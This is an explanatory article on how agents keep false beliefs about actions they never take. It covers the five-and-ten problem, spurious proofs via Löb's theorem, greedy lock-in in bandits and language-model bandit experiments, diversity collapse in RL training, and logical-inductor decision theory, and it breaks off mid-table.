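# Forced exploration as a remedy for false beliefs about actions an agent never takes

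## How can an agent hold a false belief about an action it never takes?

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Most artificial agents are designed to estimate how well each available action would turn out and take the one with the highest estimate. An agent usually gets evidence about an action only by taking it, so if it wrongly rates an action as poor, it can avoid that action forever and never discover the mistake. The standard remedy is forced exploration, in which the designer makes the agent sometimes take actions it does not favour so that experience can correct its estimates.

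This is a common practical problem in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from reward by trial and error. Researchers on the foundations of agency, many of them at or around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, found a stranger version in which agents know everything about their situation, including their own source code, and still choose badly.

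### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets, so it should take the $10. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use this choice to show how hard it is to write a procedure that reliably takes the $10 once the agent can reason about itself as part of the world.

The problem comes from the agent's knowledge of itself. The output of a deterministic program is a mathematical fact about its code, so an agent that knows its own code may be able to deduce which bill it takes. Suppose it takes the $5. Then "the agent takes the $10" contradicts what the agent can prove, but the agent has to evaluate that scenario to compare the bills. *5-and-10*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, gives an informal version of what can go wrong. A money-optimiser imagines choosing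 the $5, recalls that it always chooses the larger sum, infers that the $5 must be the larger sum, and takes it.

People do not get stuck like this, and it is not obvious why. In a comment under *Decision Theory* (2018), Demski suggests that a person who knows she will take the $10 may also have absurd ideas about the alternative, for instance that she would have to be blind to take the $5. These ideas do her no harm, because she takes the $10 anyway. A formal agent can instead take the $5 and hold absurd expectations about the $10.

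### Two meanings of "if"

Formal logic mostly uses the material conditional, written P → Q, which is false only when P is true and Q is false. If the "if" part is false, the conditional is true whatever the "then" part is. For an agent that takes the $5 instead of the $10, "if it takes the $10, it gets $10" and "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" are therefore both true.

A counterfactual is a different kind of conditional, about what would happen if something were the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates the difference with the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, since somebody killed him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is, as far as anyone knows, false. On the most popular account among philosophers, due to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, a counterfactual is true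 when its "then" part holds in the closest possible worlds where its "if" part holds, meaning those that differ least from the actual world. Informally, the closest world in which the agent takes the $10 contains the same two bills, and the agent gets $10.

Building the agent with counterfactuals is difficult because nobody has a satisfactory formal account of them that covers this case. A deterministic program returns the same output in every logically possible world. Under the Lewis-Stalnaker semantics, a counterfactual is automatically true if its "if" part holds in no accessible world, so any counterfactual about the program returning something else is again vacuously true. Demski and Garrabrant call the kind of conditional the agent needs a counterlogical, which is a conditional about a logically impossible supposition, and note that this need rules out most existing theories of counterfactuals.

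A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* says that the whole problem comes from using the logical "if" as a stand-in for the counterfactual one, and that nobody should be surprised that the substitution has limits. This seems to be the right diagnosis of the proof-based case, but it does not supply a counterfactual conditional to use instead. Agents that use probabilities in place of material conditionals also have a closely related problem.

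### Löb's theorem and the proof for the $5

The formal version of the failure depends on a theorem about what a mathematical theory can prove about its own proofs. Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the natural numbers, can express statements about proofs and programs by coding them as numbers. Write □P for "P is provable". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, the logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about sentences that assert their own provability, and Martin Löb found the answer. Löb's theorem is that Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P" only when it already proves P itself:

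If the theory proves □P → P, then it proves P.

The theory can also prove a formalised version of this fact:

□(□P → P) → □P

Peano arithmetic proves □P → P (if P is provable, then P is true) only for the sentences P that it proves anyway, which is surprising because everything it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, one can therefore prove P by showing within the theory that a proof of P would make P true. Most sentences have no such link between proof and truth, but sentences about an agent that acts on proofs do.

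In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the agent and the world can refer to each other's code. They work roughly as follows, where A is the agent's action and U is the money it receives.

```
Agent:
    look for a proof, within a long time limit, of a sentence like
        (A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)
    found one with x greater than y?  take the $5
    otherwise                         take the $10

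World:
    U = value of the bill taken
```

The design looks safe because the agent takes the $10 by default and takes the $5 only if it proves that the $5 is better. The argument that follows uses the sentence P, "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. The agent searches long enough to find it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
3. The world then pays $5, so "if A = 5 then U = 5" is true.
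4. The agent does not take the $10, so "if A = 10 then U = 0" is a material conditional with a false "if" part, and it too is true.
5. Hence P is true. This reasoning uses only the code of the agent and the world, so the proof system can carry it out, and it proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
7. The agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

The argument requires a time limit long enough for the agent to find the proof. If the agent first finds a different proof with x greater than y, it still takes the $5.

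P is true and its proof is valid. The falsehood comes from a design that uses P to guide the choice, as though taking the $10 bill would really have paid nothing. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof a spurious proof. In settings less tied to proofs, they use the term "spurious counterfactuals" for false beliefs about what an untaken action would bring, which persist because the agent does not take the action. Thinking longer does not help, because a longer search makes it more certain that the agent will find the proof.

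Demski and Garrabrant concede that the agent's code is rigged, because it takes the $5 only if it finds a proof. They then consider an agent that accepts any proof linking both actions to payoffs, tries short proofs first, and takes whichever action the proof favours. In this simple world that agent takes the $10, since the proof of the correct payoffs is very short. But if the world program is replaced with one that behaves identically and is harder to predict, that proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly changes.

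### A valid proof from a bad source

The length effect goes back to an example in Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent does whatever its earlier self would have wanted to commit to. In Slepnev's example, the agent's payoff is 5 if it returns action 1 and 10 otherwise. A separate program gives the agent a proof. The agent checks the proof and acts on it only if it is valid and shows, for some action a and payoff u, that returning a yields exactly u and that not returning a yields at most u.

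The supplier, however, searches for a proof of the statement X: "if the agent returns 1 the payoff is 5, and if it does not return 1 the payoff is at most 5." If X is provable, the supplier finds the proof and gives it to the agent, the agent returns 1, and the payoff is 5. X is then true, because its first claim holds and its claim about the other actions is vacuous. So a proof of X would make X true, and by Löb's theorem X is provable. The agent therefore returns 1 and gets 5, although 10 was available.

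Slepnev concludes that an agent of this kind cannot rely on just any module guaranteed to return valid mathematics, because valid mathematics can make it choose arbitrary actions. The module in the example is designed to mislead the agent, but one designed without that aim could cause the same error. Suppose the world runs a long computation before returning the 10. The natural proof that the other action is best must work through that computation, but the spurious proof can skip it. A search that looks first at actions with short proofs may therefore find the spurious one. If the slow branch returned 0 instead of 10, the same agent might choose correctly for the same bad reason, so a good choice in a test is weak evidence of sound reasoning.

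Not every proof-based agent is vulnerable. Fallenstein's technical note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, compares several designs. A satisficer needs only a proof that its chosen action achieves some fixed standard. It is not vulnerable because it takes that action, so the conditional it relies on is not vacuous. A maximiser is vulnerable because it has to prove something about the actions it rejects. So is what Fallenstein calls a "meliorizer", an agent that keeps a fallback option and abandons it only if it proves that something else is better. That proof must include a claim about the fallback, which the agent does not take once it acts on the proof.

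### When the beliefs are probabilities

Real agents seldom prove anything about their choices, and it is tempting to think that a dose of uncertainty dissolves the problem. Consider an agent that rates actions by conditional expected utility, the utility it expects given that it takes a certain action, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is:

E[U | A = a] = Σ u · P(U = u | A = a), summed over the possible utilities u

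where P(U = u | A = a) = P(U = u and A = a) / P(A = a).

If the agent is certain that it will not take action a, then P(A = a) and the numerator are both zero, so the expectation is 0/0, which is undefined. An idealised Bayesian agent that knows its own code has this certainty by default, because standard probability theory gives every logical truth probability 1, and what that code outputs is a logical truth.

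The obvious fix is to require that every action keep some positive probability. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, explicitly assume this for agents that predict their own actions along with everything else they observe, and call it "a grain of uncertainty". The conditional expectation is then well defined for every action, but it can still be inaccurate.

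An agent's estimate of the value of an action it never takes can rest on very little probability. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.999 to taking the $5 and 0.001 to taking the $10, and thinks that taking the $10 would pay either $10 or nothing. It prefers the $5 if it gives a probability of more than 0.0005 to taking the $10 and getting nothing. A shift of 0.0005 in its beliefs about an action it has no data on can therefore change its choice.

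The agent's expectations in that region are also unlikely to be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is confident it always takes the left path, but thinks a cosmic ray might damage its circuits and send it right. It therefore expects that if it goes right, it will be malfunctioning, with all sorts of bad consequences. If that is why it always goes left, something has gone wrong, because it is predicting the effects of broken hardware, which have nothing to do with where the right-hand path leads.

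Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show mathematically that an agent can give every finite history positive probability and still predict badly. Their agent is a variant of AIXI, an idealised and uncomputable agent that considers all computable environments and favours simple ones. The variant models its own actions jointly with its observations. They prove that on some sequences of actions its predictor fails to learn an environment that only repeats the agent's last action back to it. An adversary has to pick those actions, and the agent's own policy may never produce them, so the result does not show that the agent would fail in practice. A normalised version of the predictor does learn deterministic environments.

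The same problem arises in game theory when players learn about one another. Meulemans and colleagues, reviewing work by Kalai and Lehrer from the 1990s, note that a player needs beliefs about situations its own strategy never reaches in order to plan, but these beliefs can be wrong and "never falsified by observation". In repeated games where everyone sees every move, the resulting play still matches some Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Kalai and Lehrer later showed that this equivalence fails in more general settings, such as those where players see only part of what happens.

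### Greedy agents and exploration

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent picks actions. An action value, usually written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the reward that follows action a in situation s, including later rewards. A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest current value. In the simplest learners, each reward updates only the value of the action that produced it, so a greedy agent's estimates for actions it doesn't take do not change.

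ε-exploration breaks the habit. With a small probability ε the agent takes a randomly or pseudorandomly chosen action, and otherwise it takes the one it rates best. With two actions, ε = 0.01 and a fair coin for the exploratory choice, the less favoured action still comes up about 50 times in 10,000 rounds.

Forced exploration differs from adding a grain of uncertainty. In the comments under *Decision Theory*, a reader proposed giving every action a tiny probability to keep the counterfactuals sensible. Garrabrant replied that this was really "a grain of exploration", since the agent would sometimes take the $10. He argued that uncertainty alone would be worse, because an agent that never takes the $10 is not justified in thinking it might, whereas exploration makes that uncertainty correct.

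Forced exploration works only if the agent cannot predict when it will explore. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that could tell exploratory rounds from ordinary ones might treat them as separate cases and not apply what it learned in one to the other. The chicken rule is the analogous device for agents that reason by proof. It makes an agent immediately take any action that it proves it will not take.

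### News and causes

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) uses its estimates to choose the action that would be the best news, meaning the one with the highest E[U | A = a]. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the action with the best causal effects, holding fixed whatever the action does not cause. Given accurate beliefs, both theories lead to the same choice in the five-and-ten problem. They can lead to different choices when something in the world is correlated with the agent's choice without being an effect of it.

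In Newcomb's problem, the classic case, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box holding $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. If the prediction is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes, the conditional expectation is $990,000 for taking only the closed box and $11,000 for taking both, so EDT recommends taking only the closed box. CDT recommends taking both, because the closed box's contents are already fixed and the open box adds $1,000 either way.

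The prisoner's dilemma against a copy has the same structure. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. When the opponent runs identical code, evidential decision theory recommends cooperating because the copy will do the same. Causal decision theory recommends defecting because one player's choice does not cause the other's. Löb's theorem can even help the players cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses it to construct programs that read each other's source code and reach mutual cooperation by proof.

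EDT and CDT both need a value for the action the agent ends up rejecting. EDT uses a conditional expectation, which divides by the action's probability, and that probability may be small or zero. A CDT agent can assign a value to an action of probability zero, but only by using a causal model. If the model is wrong about an action the agent never takes, the agent's ordinary experience may never reveal the error.

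In all these settings, the belief keeps the agent from taking the action, so the belief is never tested. The problem is worst for the proof-based agent, because declining the $10 makes its conditional about the $10 true. A learner's low estimate stays false, but the learner never makes an observation that would count against it. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) identifies the same problem in agents built on logical inductors, which assign probabilities to logical sentences. Only agents that underestimate an action get stuck this way. An agent that thinks the $10 bill is worth nothing leaves it and never corrects its estimate, while an agent that thinks the bill is worth $50 takes it, receives $10 and revises its estimate.

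## Why does a reinforcement learner that never explores get stuck?

The simplest setting in which a learner can get stuck is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A learner repeatedly chooses one of several arms, and each arm gives a random reward from its own fixed distribution. The learner does not know the distributions and sees only the reward of the arm it pulls. Because its choices do not change the distributions, the only difficulty is the conflict between exploration, which means trying arms to learn about them, and exploitation, which means pulling the arm that looks best.

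A natural estimate of an arm's value is the average of the rewards it has paid so far. When arm a pays r on its n-th pull, the learner updates the average like this:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + (1/n) · (r − Q(a))

The estimate moves a fraction 1/n of the way towards the new reward, and the estimates for the other arms stay the same.

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, handles problems in which actions also change the situation. Suppose the learner takes action a in situation s, receives reward r and ends up in situation s′. The update is:

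Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here α is a step size between 0 and 1, γ is a discount on later rewards, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Only the entry for the action just taken changes, so Q(s, a) stays fixed while the learner avoids a in s. An error can also spread backwards, because a learner that underrates the one good action in s′ will underrate the actions that lead to s′ and may stop going there.

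Learners that store their estimates in a neural network are a partial exception, because training on one action can change the estimate for another. But this change comes from how the network generalises, not from evidence about the untaken action, so it may make the estimate better or worse.

### A worked example

Suppose one arm always pays 5. A second, risky arm pays 12.5 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, so it pays 10 on average. A learner pulls each arm once, then always pulls the one with the higher average payoff so far.

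With probability 0.2, the first pull of the risky arm pays nothing. Its estimate is then 0, and the safe arm's estimate is 5. The safe arm always pays exactly 5, so the ranking never changes. The learner pulls the safe arm forever and earns 5 less per round, on average, than the risky arm would pay. The learner can also get stuck after a lucky first pull. If the risky arm pays 12.5 and then nothing twice, its average falls to about 4.17 and the learner drops it. The total chance of eventual lock-in, including these later runs of bad luck, is about 0.24.

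Now suppose the learner explores with probability ε = 0.05 and picks between the two arms at random when it does. Exploration then selects the risky arm in 2.5% of rounds, so a learner stuck on the safe arm next tries the risky one after 40 rounds on average. With probability 0.8 that trial yields 12.5, which lifts the estimate from 0 to 6.25, and the learner switches. If the trial fails, the learner has to wait for more trials. Once it prefers the risky arm, exploration makes it pull the safe arm in 2.5% of rounds, which lowers its expected reward by 0.025 × 5 = 0.125 a round.

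### Regret

Regret measures how much a learner loses by not pulling the best arm every time. *DORA Explorer* (2026), a paper on exploration in language models, uses the standard definition for T rounds:

R(T) = T · μ* − E[ μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T) ]

where μ* is the mean reward of the best arm and μ(aₜ) is the mean reward of the arm pulled in round t. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, and the learner in effect finds the best arm. If regret grows in proportion to T, the learner never stops losing.

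Lock-in makes regret linear because it happens with a fixed probability and then loses a fixed amount of reward each round. In the example, an unlucky first pull alone adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 to expected regret in every later round, or about 10,000 over 10,000 rounds. Constant exploration also has linear regret, but at 0.125 per round it adds up to roughly 1,250 over the same period. To avoid linear regret altogether, the learner has to explore less over time without stopping too soon.

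### A seller who settles on the wrong price

Economists studied this problem long before the current work on artificial agents. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, modelled a seller who chooses among a finite set of prices, each treated as an arm, without knowing how likely customers are to buy at each one. Rothschild found that even a seller who follows the best possible policy is not certain to learn the demand for its product, and can settle on an inferior price and charge it forever.

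This seller plans ahead and accounts for the value of information, so it is not greedy in the sense used above, but it cares less about later profits than present ones. Trying another price costs money now and pays off only in the future. After enough bad luck with a price, the seller expects another trial of it to cost more than it is worth. An impatient agent can therefore get locked in even when it plans optimally. Some Bayesian agents instead avoid exploring because their prior beliefs make it look dangerous.

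### Starting with high hopes

A simple remedy is to start every estimate too high. When a greedy learner tries an arm, the reward is lower than estimated, so it moves on to an arm it has not tried yet. This is enough in a bandit whose rewards are not random, because a single pull reveals the arm's reward.

Optimistic starting values are not enough when rewards are noisy. If the first reward simply replaces the starting value, optimism only guarantees that the learner tries every arm once, which the learner in the example already does. Suppose instead that the starting value counts as one imaginary reward of 15. One failure lowers the risky arm's estimate to 7.5. The safe arm's average falls from 15 towards 5 and eventually drops below 7.5, so the learner tries the risky arm again. But two failures in a row lower the risky arm's estimate to 5, and the learner never returns to it because the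 safe arm's average always stays slightly above 5. The chance of lock-in falls from about 0.24 to about 0.04. A higher starting value would lower it further, but a long enough run of failures can still cause lock-in with any finite starting value.

The Upper Confidence Bound algorithm, or UCB, avoids this by renewing the optimism. It pulls the arm with the highest value of

Q(a) + C · √(log t / N(a))

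where t is the number of rounds so far, N(a) is the number of times the learner has pulled arm a, and C is a constant. The bonus for a neglected arm keeps growing with t, so the learner always comes back to it eventually. UCB explores without random choices, and many of the experiments below use it as a yardstick.

### When greedy learning works

Greedy learning does not always fail. The learner in the example knows nothing about how the two arms are related, but in many problems the reward of one arm is informative about another. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives the exact conditions under which this information is enough for greedy learning to succeed. The learner in the paper knows a set F of possible reward functions, including the true function f*, each of which gives a mean reward for every arm. In each round, it finds the function in F that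 best fits the data by least squares and pulls the arm with the highest mean reward under that function.

The condition for success is self-identifiability. A problem is self-identifiable if, for every suboptimal arm, knowing that arm's true mean is enough to conclude that the arm is suboptimal. The problem fails this condition exactly when F contains a decoy, which is a function f′ whose best arm a′ satisfies

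f′(a′) = f*(a′) < f*(a*)

where a* is the arm that is really best. The decoy gives the wrong best arm but is right about how much that arm pays. In the example, "the safe arm pays 5 and the risky arm averages 2" is a decoy. A learner that believes it pulls the safe arm and receives 5 every time, just as it expected. If the learner knew in advance that the two means add up to 15, there would be no decoy, because a safe arm worth 5 would imply a risky arm worth 10.

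Slivkins and colleagues prove that when F is finite and the problem is self-identifiable, the greedy learner's regret grows at most logarithmically, whatever data it starts with. If there is a decoy and the learner starts with one sample of each arm, it has a positive probability of pulling the decoy's arm forever, so its expected regret is linear. This happens when the first samples of all the other arms match the decoy's predictions and the running average of the decoy's arm then stays close to its true mean. The two events are independent and each has positive probability, so they can occur together.

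The probability of failure may be very small, since the lower bound they prove shrinks exponentially as the number of arms grows. Greedy learning succeeds on self-identifiable problems because they are easy, which makes the positive half of the result weaker than it sounds. Almost any algorithm achieves sublinear regret on these problems, provided that it stops pulling an arm once the data give an accurate estimate of its mean reward and strong evidence that it is suboptimal. They also find decoys for almost all instances of several standard problems, including those where the reward is a linear function of an arm's features and those where similar arms must have similar rewards.

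Varied contexts can help a greedy learner avoid getting stuck. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information before each choice, such as facts about the user it is serving. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of an arm's features in that context, with the same unknown weights for all arms. If the features of every arm vary enough to cover all directions, the problem is self-identifiable, because even a greedy learner gets enough equations to solve for all the weights. Very small variations around a single context are sufficient. But if one of the weights affects only one arm, the learner can avoid that arm and stay wrong about the weight. Variety also helps little when the learner can only generalise to similar cases, and decoys are again typical in contextual problems of that kind.

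Having many arms also helps, because a learner that wrongly drops one good arm loses little if many others are nearly as good. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) proves near-optimal worst-case bounds for a greedy learner that uses only a subsample of the arms when there are many or infinitely many. It recommends greedy learning for many practical problems. This reasoning doesn't apply to a choice between two bills, where only one arm is good.

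### Beliefs that confirm themselves

A decoy is a false model that makes only correct predictions as long as the agent acts on it. In 1993 the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced a similar idea for games, the self-confirming equilibrium. Each player does what is best given its beliefs, which fit everything it observes but can be wrong about how others would respond to moves nobody makes. A firm might stay out of a market because it expects the existing seller to start a price war. Even if the seller would have tolerated a competitor, the firm never finds out. In that case the outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, because the firm would do better by entering.

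*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) develops a version for a single agent with beliefs about causes. It defines a steady state as a set of beliefs and an action, where the action is optimal given the beliefs and its results do not change them. In the paper's example, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual before every sunrise because it believes the sun would otherwise not rise. The tribe expects a utility of 9 from performing the ritual and 0 from skipping it. The sun rises every morning, as both the true model and the tribe's false one predict.

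The agents in this model are forward-looking and value information, like Rothschild's seller. But the tribe is certain of its false model, so it expects to learn nothing by skipping the ritual and would not explore even if it were perfectly patient.

Halpern and colleagues contrast the tribe with a colonial governor who pays a bounty for dead cobras. The governor thinks the bounty will reduce the number of snakes, but people breed cobras to collect the money, and the number rises. Because he overrates the bounty, he tries it and gets a utility of −5 instead of the −1 he expected. He then gives up his model and cancels the bounty.

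### Language models as bandit players

A language model can play a bandit without any change to its parameters. The experimenter describes the arms, lists the rewards so far, and asks the model to choose. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that models often choose greedily, even though their training data includes text about exploration.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma2 models 64 bandit problems with 50 rounds each. When the models reasoned in writing before choosing, the smallest tried only 40% of 10 arms on average and the two larger ones tried 65%. With 20 arms, the larger models tried 45%. The models tried few new arms after the first 10 rounds. An arm the model never tries is a purer case of lock-in than the unlucky arm in the worked example, because the model has not seen even one bad result from it.

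The researchers asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the values and act on them. It identified the correct arm in 87% of its calculations, but in those cases it chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best arm among those already tried. This suggests that it failed to explore, but not mainly because it didn't know the right method. Making the model start by trying every arm brought its performance close to UCB's. In further training by reinforcement learning, a bonus of 1 for taking each untried action raised the share of actions tried from 50% to 70%.

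Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, found early commitment in a setting closer to how people now use such systems. A model had to delegate arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. It saw each agent's record, and the prompt warned that an agent with few attempts might be underexplored. In 30 runs of 50 rounds each, GPT-5, GPT-4 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B tended to send nearly all the questions to one agent, often the worse one. Some of this is understandable, because a gap of 10 percentage points is hard to detect in 50 rounds. But Qwen often stuck with an agent that was right only 10% of the time when the other was right 50%.

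In a follow-up with success rates of 60% and 40%, the researchers counted a run as lock-in if Qwen chose the worse agent in most of the last ten rounds. Lock-in occurred in 50% of runs with the ordinary prompt, in 23.3% when the prompt included the UCB formula, and in none when a separate program calculated the UCB values. The model could use an exploration rule with this help but could not reliably apply one by itself.

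Prior knowledge can make the problem worse. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave the arms labels that hinted at how good they were. With these labels, models explored less, and they did better when the hints were right but much worse when they were wrong. A misleading label works like a false low estimate held before any data. People seem to explore somewhat differently. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) reports that in a four-armed bandit whose rewards changed over time, models explored more than people at the start and less towards the end, while people explored at a steadier rate.

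Training on bandits improves average results but can also teach a model to give up too early. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen models on five-armed problems and tested them over 64 runs of 300 rounds. They recorded how often a player abandoned the best arm for good by a certain round:

| Player | Best arm abandoned by round 50 | By round 150 | Average reward over 300 rounds |
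|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 25.0% | 25.0% | 1.01 |
| ε-exploration, ε = 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0.90 |
| UCB | 3.1% | 4.7% | 1.04 |
| Qwen 7B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 0.79 |
| Qwen 7B, trained to match UCB's choices by reinforcement learning | 7.8% | 9.4% | 1.05 |

The greedy player abandoned the best arm in a quarter of its runs. It still earned more on average over 300 rounds than the player that kept exploring, because constant exploration at this rate reduced earnings more than lock-in did. Average earnings can therefore hide the failure completely. The untrained model never abandoned the best arm, but it spread its choices so widely that it earned the least.

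The trained model's written reasoning shows why it was greedy. In 98% of cases, it used a formula like UCB's but replaced log t, the term that prevents lock-in, with log(N(a) + 1). The bonus for an arm then depends only on how often the model has pulled that arm. If the model stops pulling it, the bonus stops growing, and nothing leads the model to try the arm again.

These experiments mostly used small models, and the strongest was GPT-5, from 2025. Newer models may explore better. But the results show that a system can describe the exploration problem correctly and still explore too little.

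### Narrowing during training

A similar process can occur when a language model is trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training adjusts the model's policy (its probability distribution over possible solutions) to make the successful attempts more likely. A method that the model rarely uses rarely appears among the attempts, so it earns little reward even if it works, while common methods become more common.

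The model keeps a nonzero probability for almost every solution, so this is not lock-in in the strict sense. But a method with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has less than a 0.1% chance of appearing in eight attempts at a problem. Not all narrowing is harmful. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes between ordinary learning, in which the model shifts from wrong solutions to right ones, and a loss of variety among the right ones.

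Researchers measure the effect with Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model for 20 passes through a set of problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average Pass@1 on two harder tests barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, meaning there were more problems it could not solve in 256 attempts.

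They attribute the decline to training on problems that the model can already solve. If one attempt in eight succeeds, 256 attempts are almost certain to include a success, so further training on that problem cannot improve Pass@256 and only makes the model's most common solutions more common. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, Pass@256 on difficult tests rose above that of the original model. Even during ordinary training, some problems that the model could not solve at first became solvable, despite the overall decline.

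*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reviews several other explanations, including one from Cui and colleagues, who trace the loss to a tendency for already likely outputs to receive the strongest reinforcement. The problem is older than language models. According to *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026), earlier reinforcement learning researchers countered it by rewarding randomness or penalising departures from a reference policy, but these methods can make training unstable or limit how much the policy improves.

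In some cases narrowing comes before a complete breakdown. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, found that accuracy rose and then suddenly collapsed under five training methods in two model families. They prove, under assumptions about the step size and the length of answers, that three common methods push nearly all the probability onto a single strategy. A fixed penalty for departing from a reference policy cannot always prevent this, because a large enough difference in reward outweighs it. Their remedy is a form of forced exploration. Another language model supplies several solution methods for each problem, the model in training must attempt them all, and an extra term in the objective keeps any one method from dominating. This improved results by up to 13.4 percentage points for the Qwen models and 11.5 for the Phi models.

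## How can a logical inductor keep undervaluing the ten dollars?

A bandit player can learn about an arm only by pulling it, but an agent that knows the code of its environment could work out what taking the $10 would pay. Proof-based agents do this and can still take the $5. Replacing proofs with degrees of confidence in mathematical claims does not guarantee a better result. An agent built on a logical inductor, which assigns such degrees of confidence and in many ways reasons very well, can still take the $5 every day forever.

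### A market in mathematical sentences

Standard probability theory makes every logical truth certain, so it cannot describe a reasoner who is unsure about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm for reasoners with limited computing time. The algorithm assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about what programs output, and revises these probabilities day by day.

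The reasoner's probabilities are prices in an imaginary market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Pₙ(φ) is the price of a sentence φ on day n.

A program called the deductive process settles the bets by publishing a growing list of proved sentences. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Traders are also programs. Each day a trader reads the price history and places orders to buy or sell shares. Its orders must vary continuously with the prices, because a trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling might leave a sentence with no stable price.

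A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible profits are not. The possibilities are all the assignments of truth values consistent with the sentences proved so far. Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has spent only $5 by then and makes 50 cents on every share it buys afterwards, so its profit grows without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit, where "efficient" means that the trader's computing time on day n is at most polynomial in n.

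This condition has strong consequences. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, a logical inductor becomes confident of this for each new input long before anyone could finish running the program. If nobody can efficiently predict the late digits of π, the inductor assigns a probability of about 10% to each one being a 7. It also develops accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. These results hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

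The algorithm lists every efficient trader and gives more weight to those near the top of the list. Each day it searches for prices at which the traders' combined orders can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

### An agent that consults the market

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* puts the five-and-ten problem in these terms. The agent faces a fresh choice on each day n. Its action Aₙ is 5 or 10, and its utility is Uₙ = Aₙ/10, so the $5 is worth 0.5 and the $10 is worth 1. The agent follows this rule:

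```
take the $5    if E[Uₙ | Aₙ = 5] > E[Uₙ | Aₙ = 10]
take the $10   otherwise
```

Both expectations come from the market's prices on day n, so each conditional probability is now a ratio of two prices. The expectation of a quantity X between 0 and 1 is an average of n probabilities:

E[X] = (1/n) · Σ Pₙ(X > i/n), summed over i from 0 to n − 1

To compute E[Uₙ | Aₙ = 10], the agent uses probabilities conditional on Aₙ = 10 in this sum. The payoff rule is trivial and the agent has ever more time to think, so it should settle on the $10. But Garrabrant shows that with some logical inductors it settles on the $5.

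### Bets with a refund

The construction depends on conditional contracts. One contract pays Uₙ dollars if the agent takes the $10. If the agent takes the $5 instead, the contract is void and both sides get their stakes back. The contract's price is the market's estimate of E[Uₙ | Aₙ = 10]. At a price of 1 cent, the buyer puts up 1 cent and the seller puts up 99 cents, which together cover the largest possible payout of $1. A second contract pays Uₙ dollars if the agent takes the $5 and is void otherwise.

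Here is what happens to 100 contracts of each kind:

| Position | Stake | Gets back if the agent takes the $5 | Gets back if the agent takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy trader buys contracts on the $5 at 50 cents | $50 | $50 (payout) | $50 (refund) |
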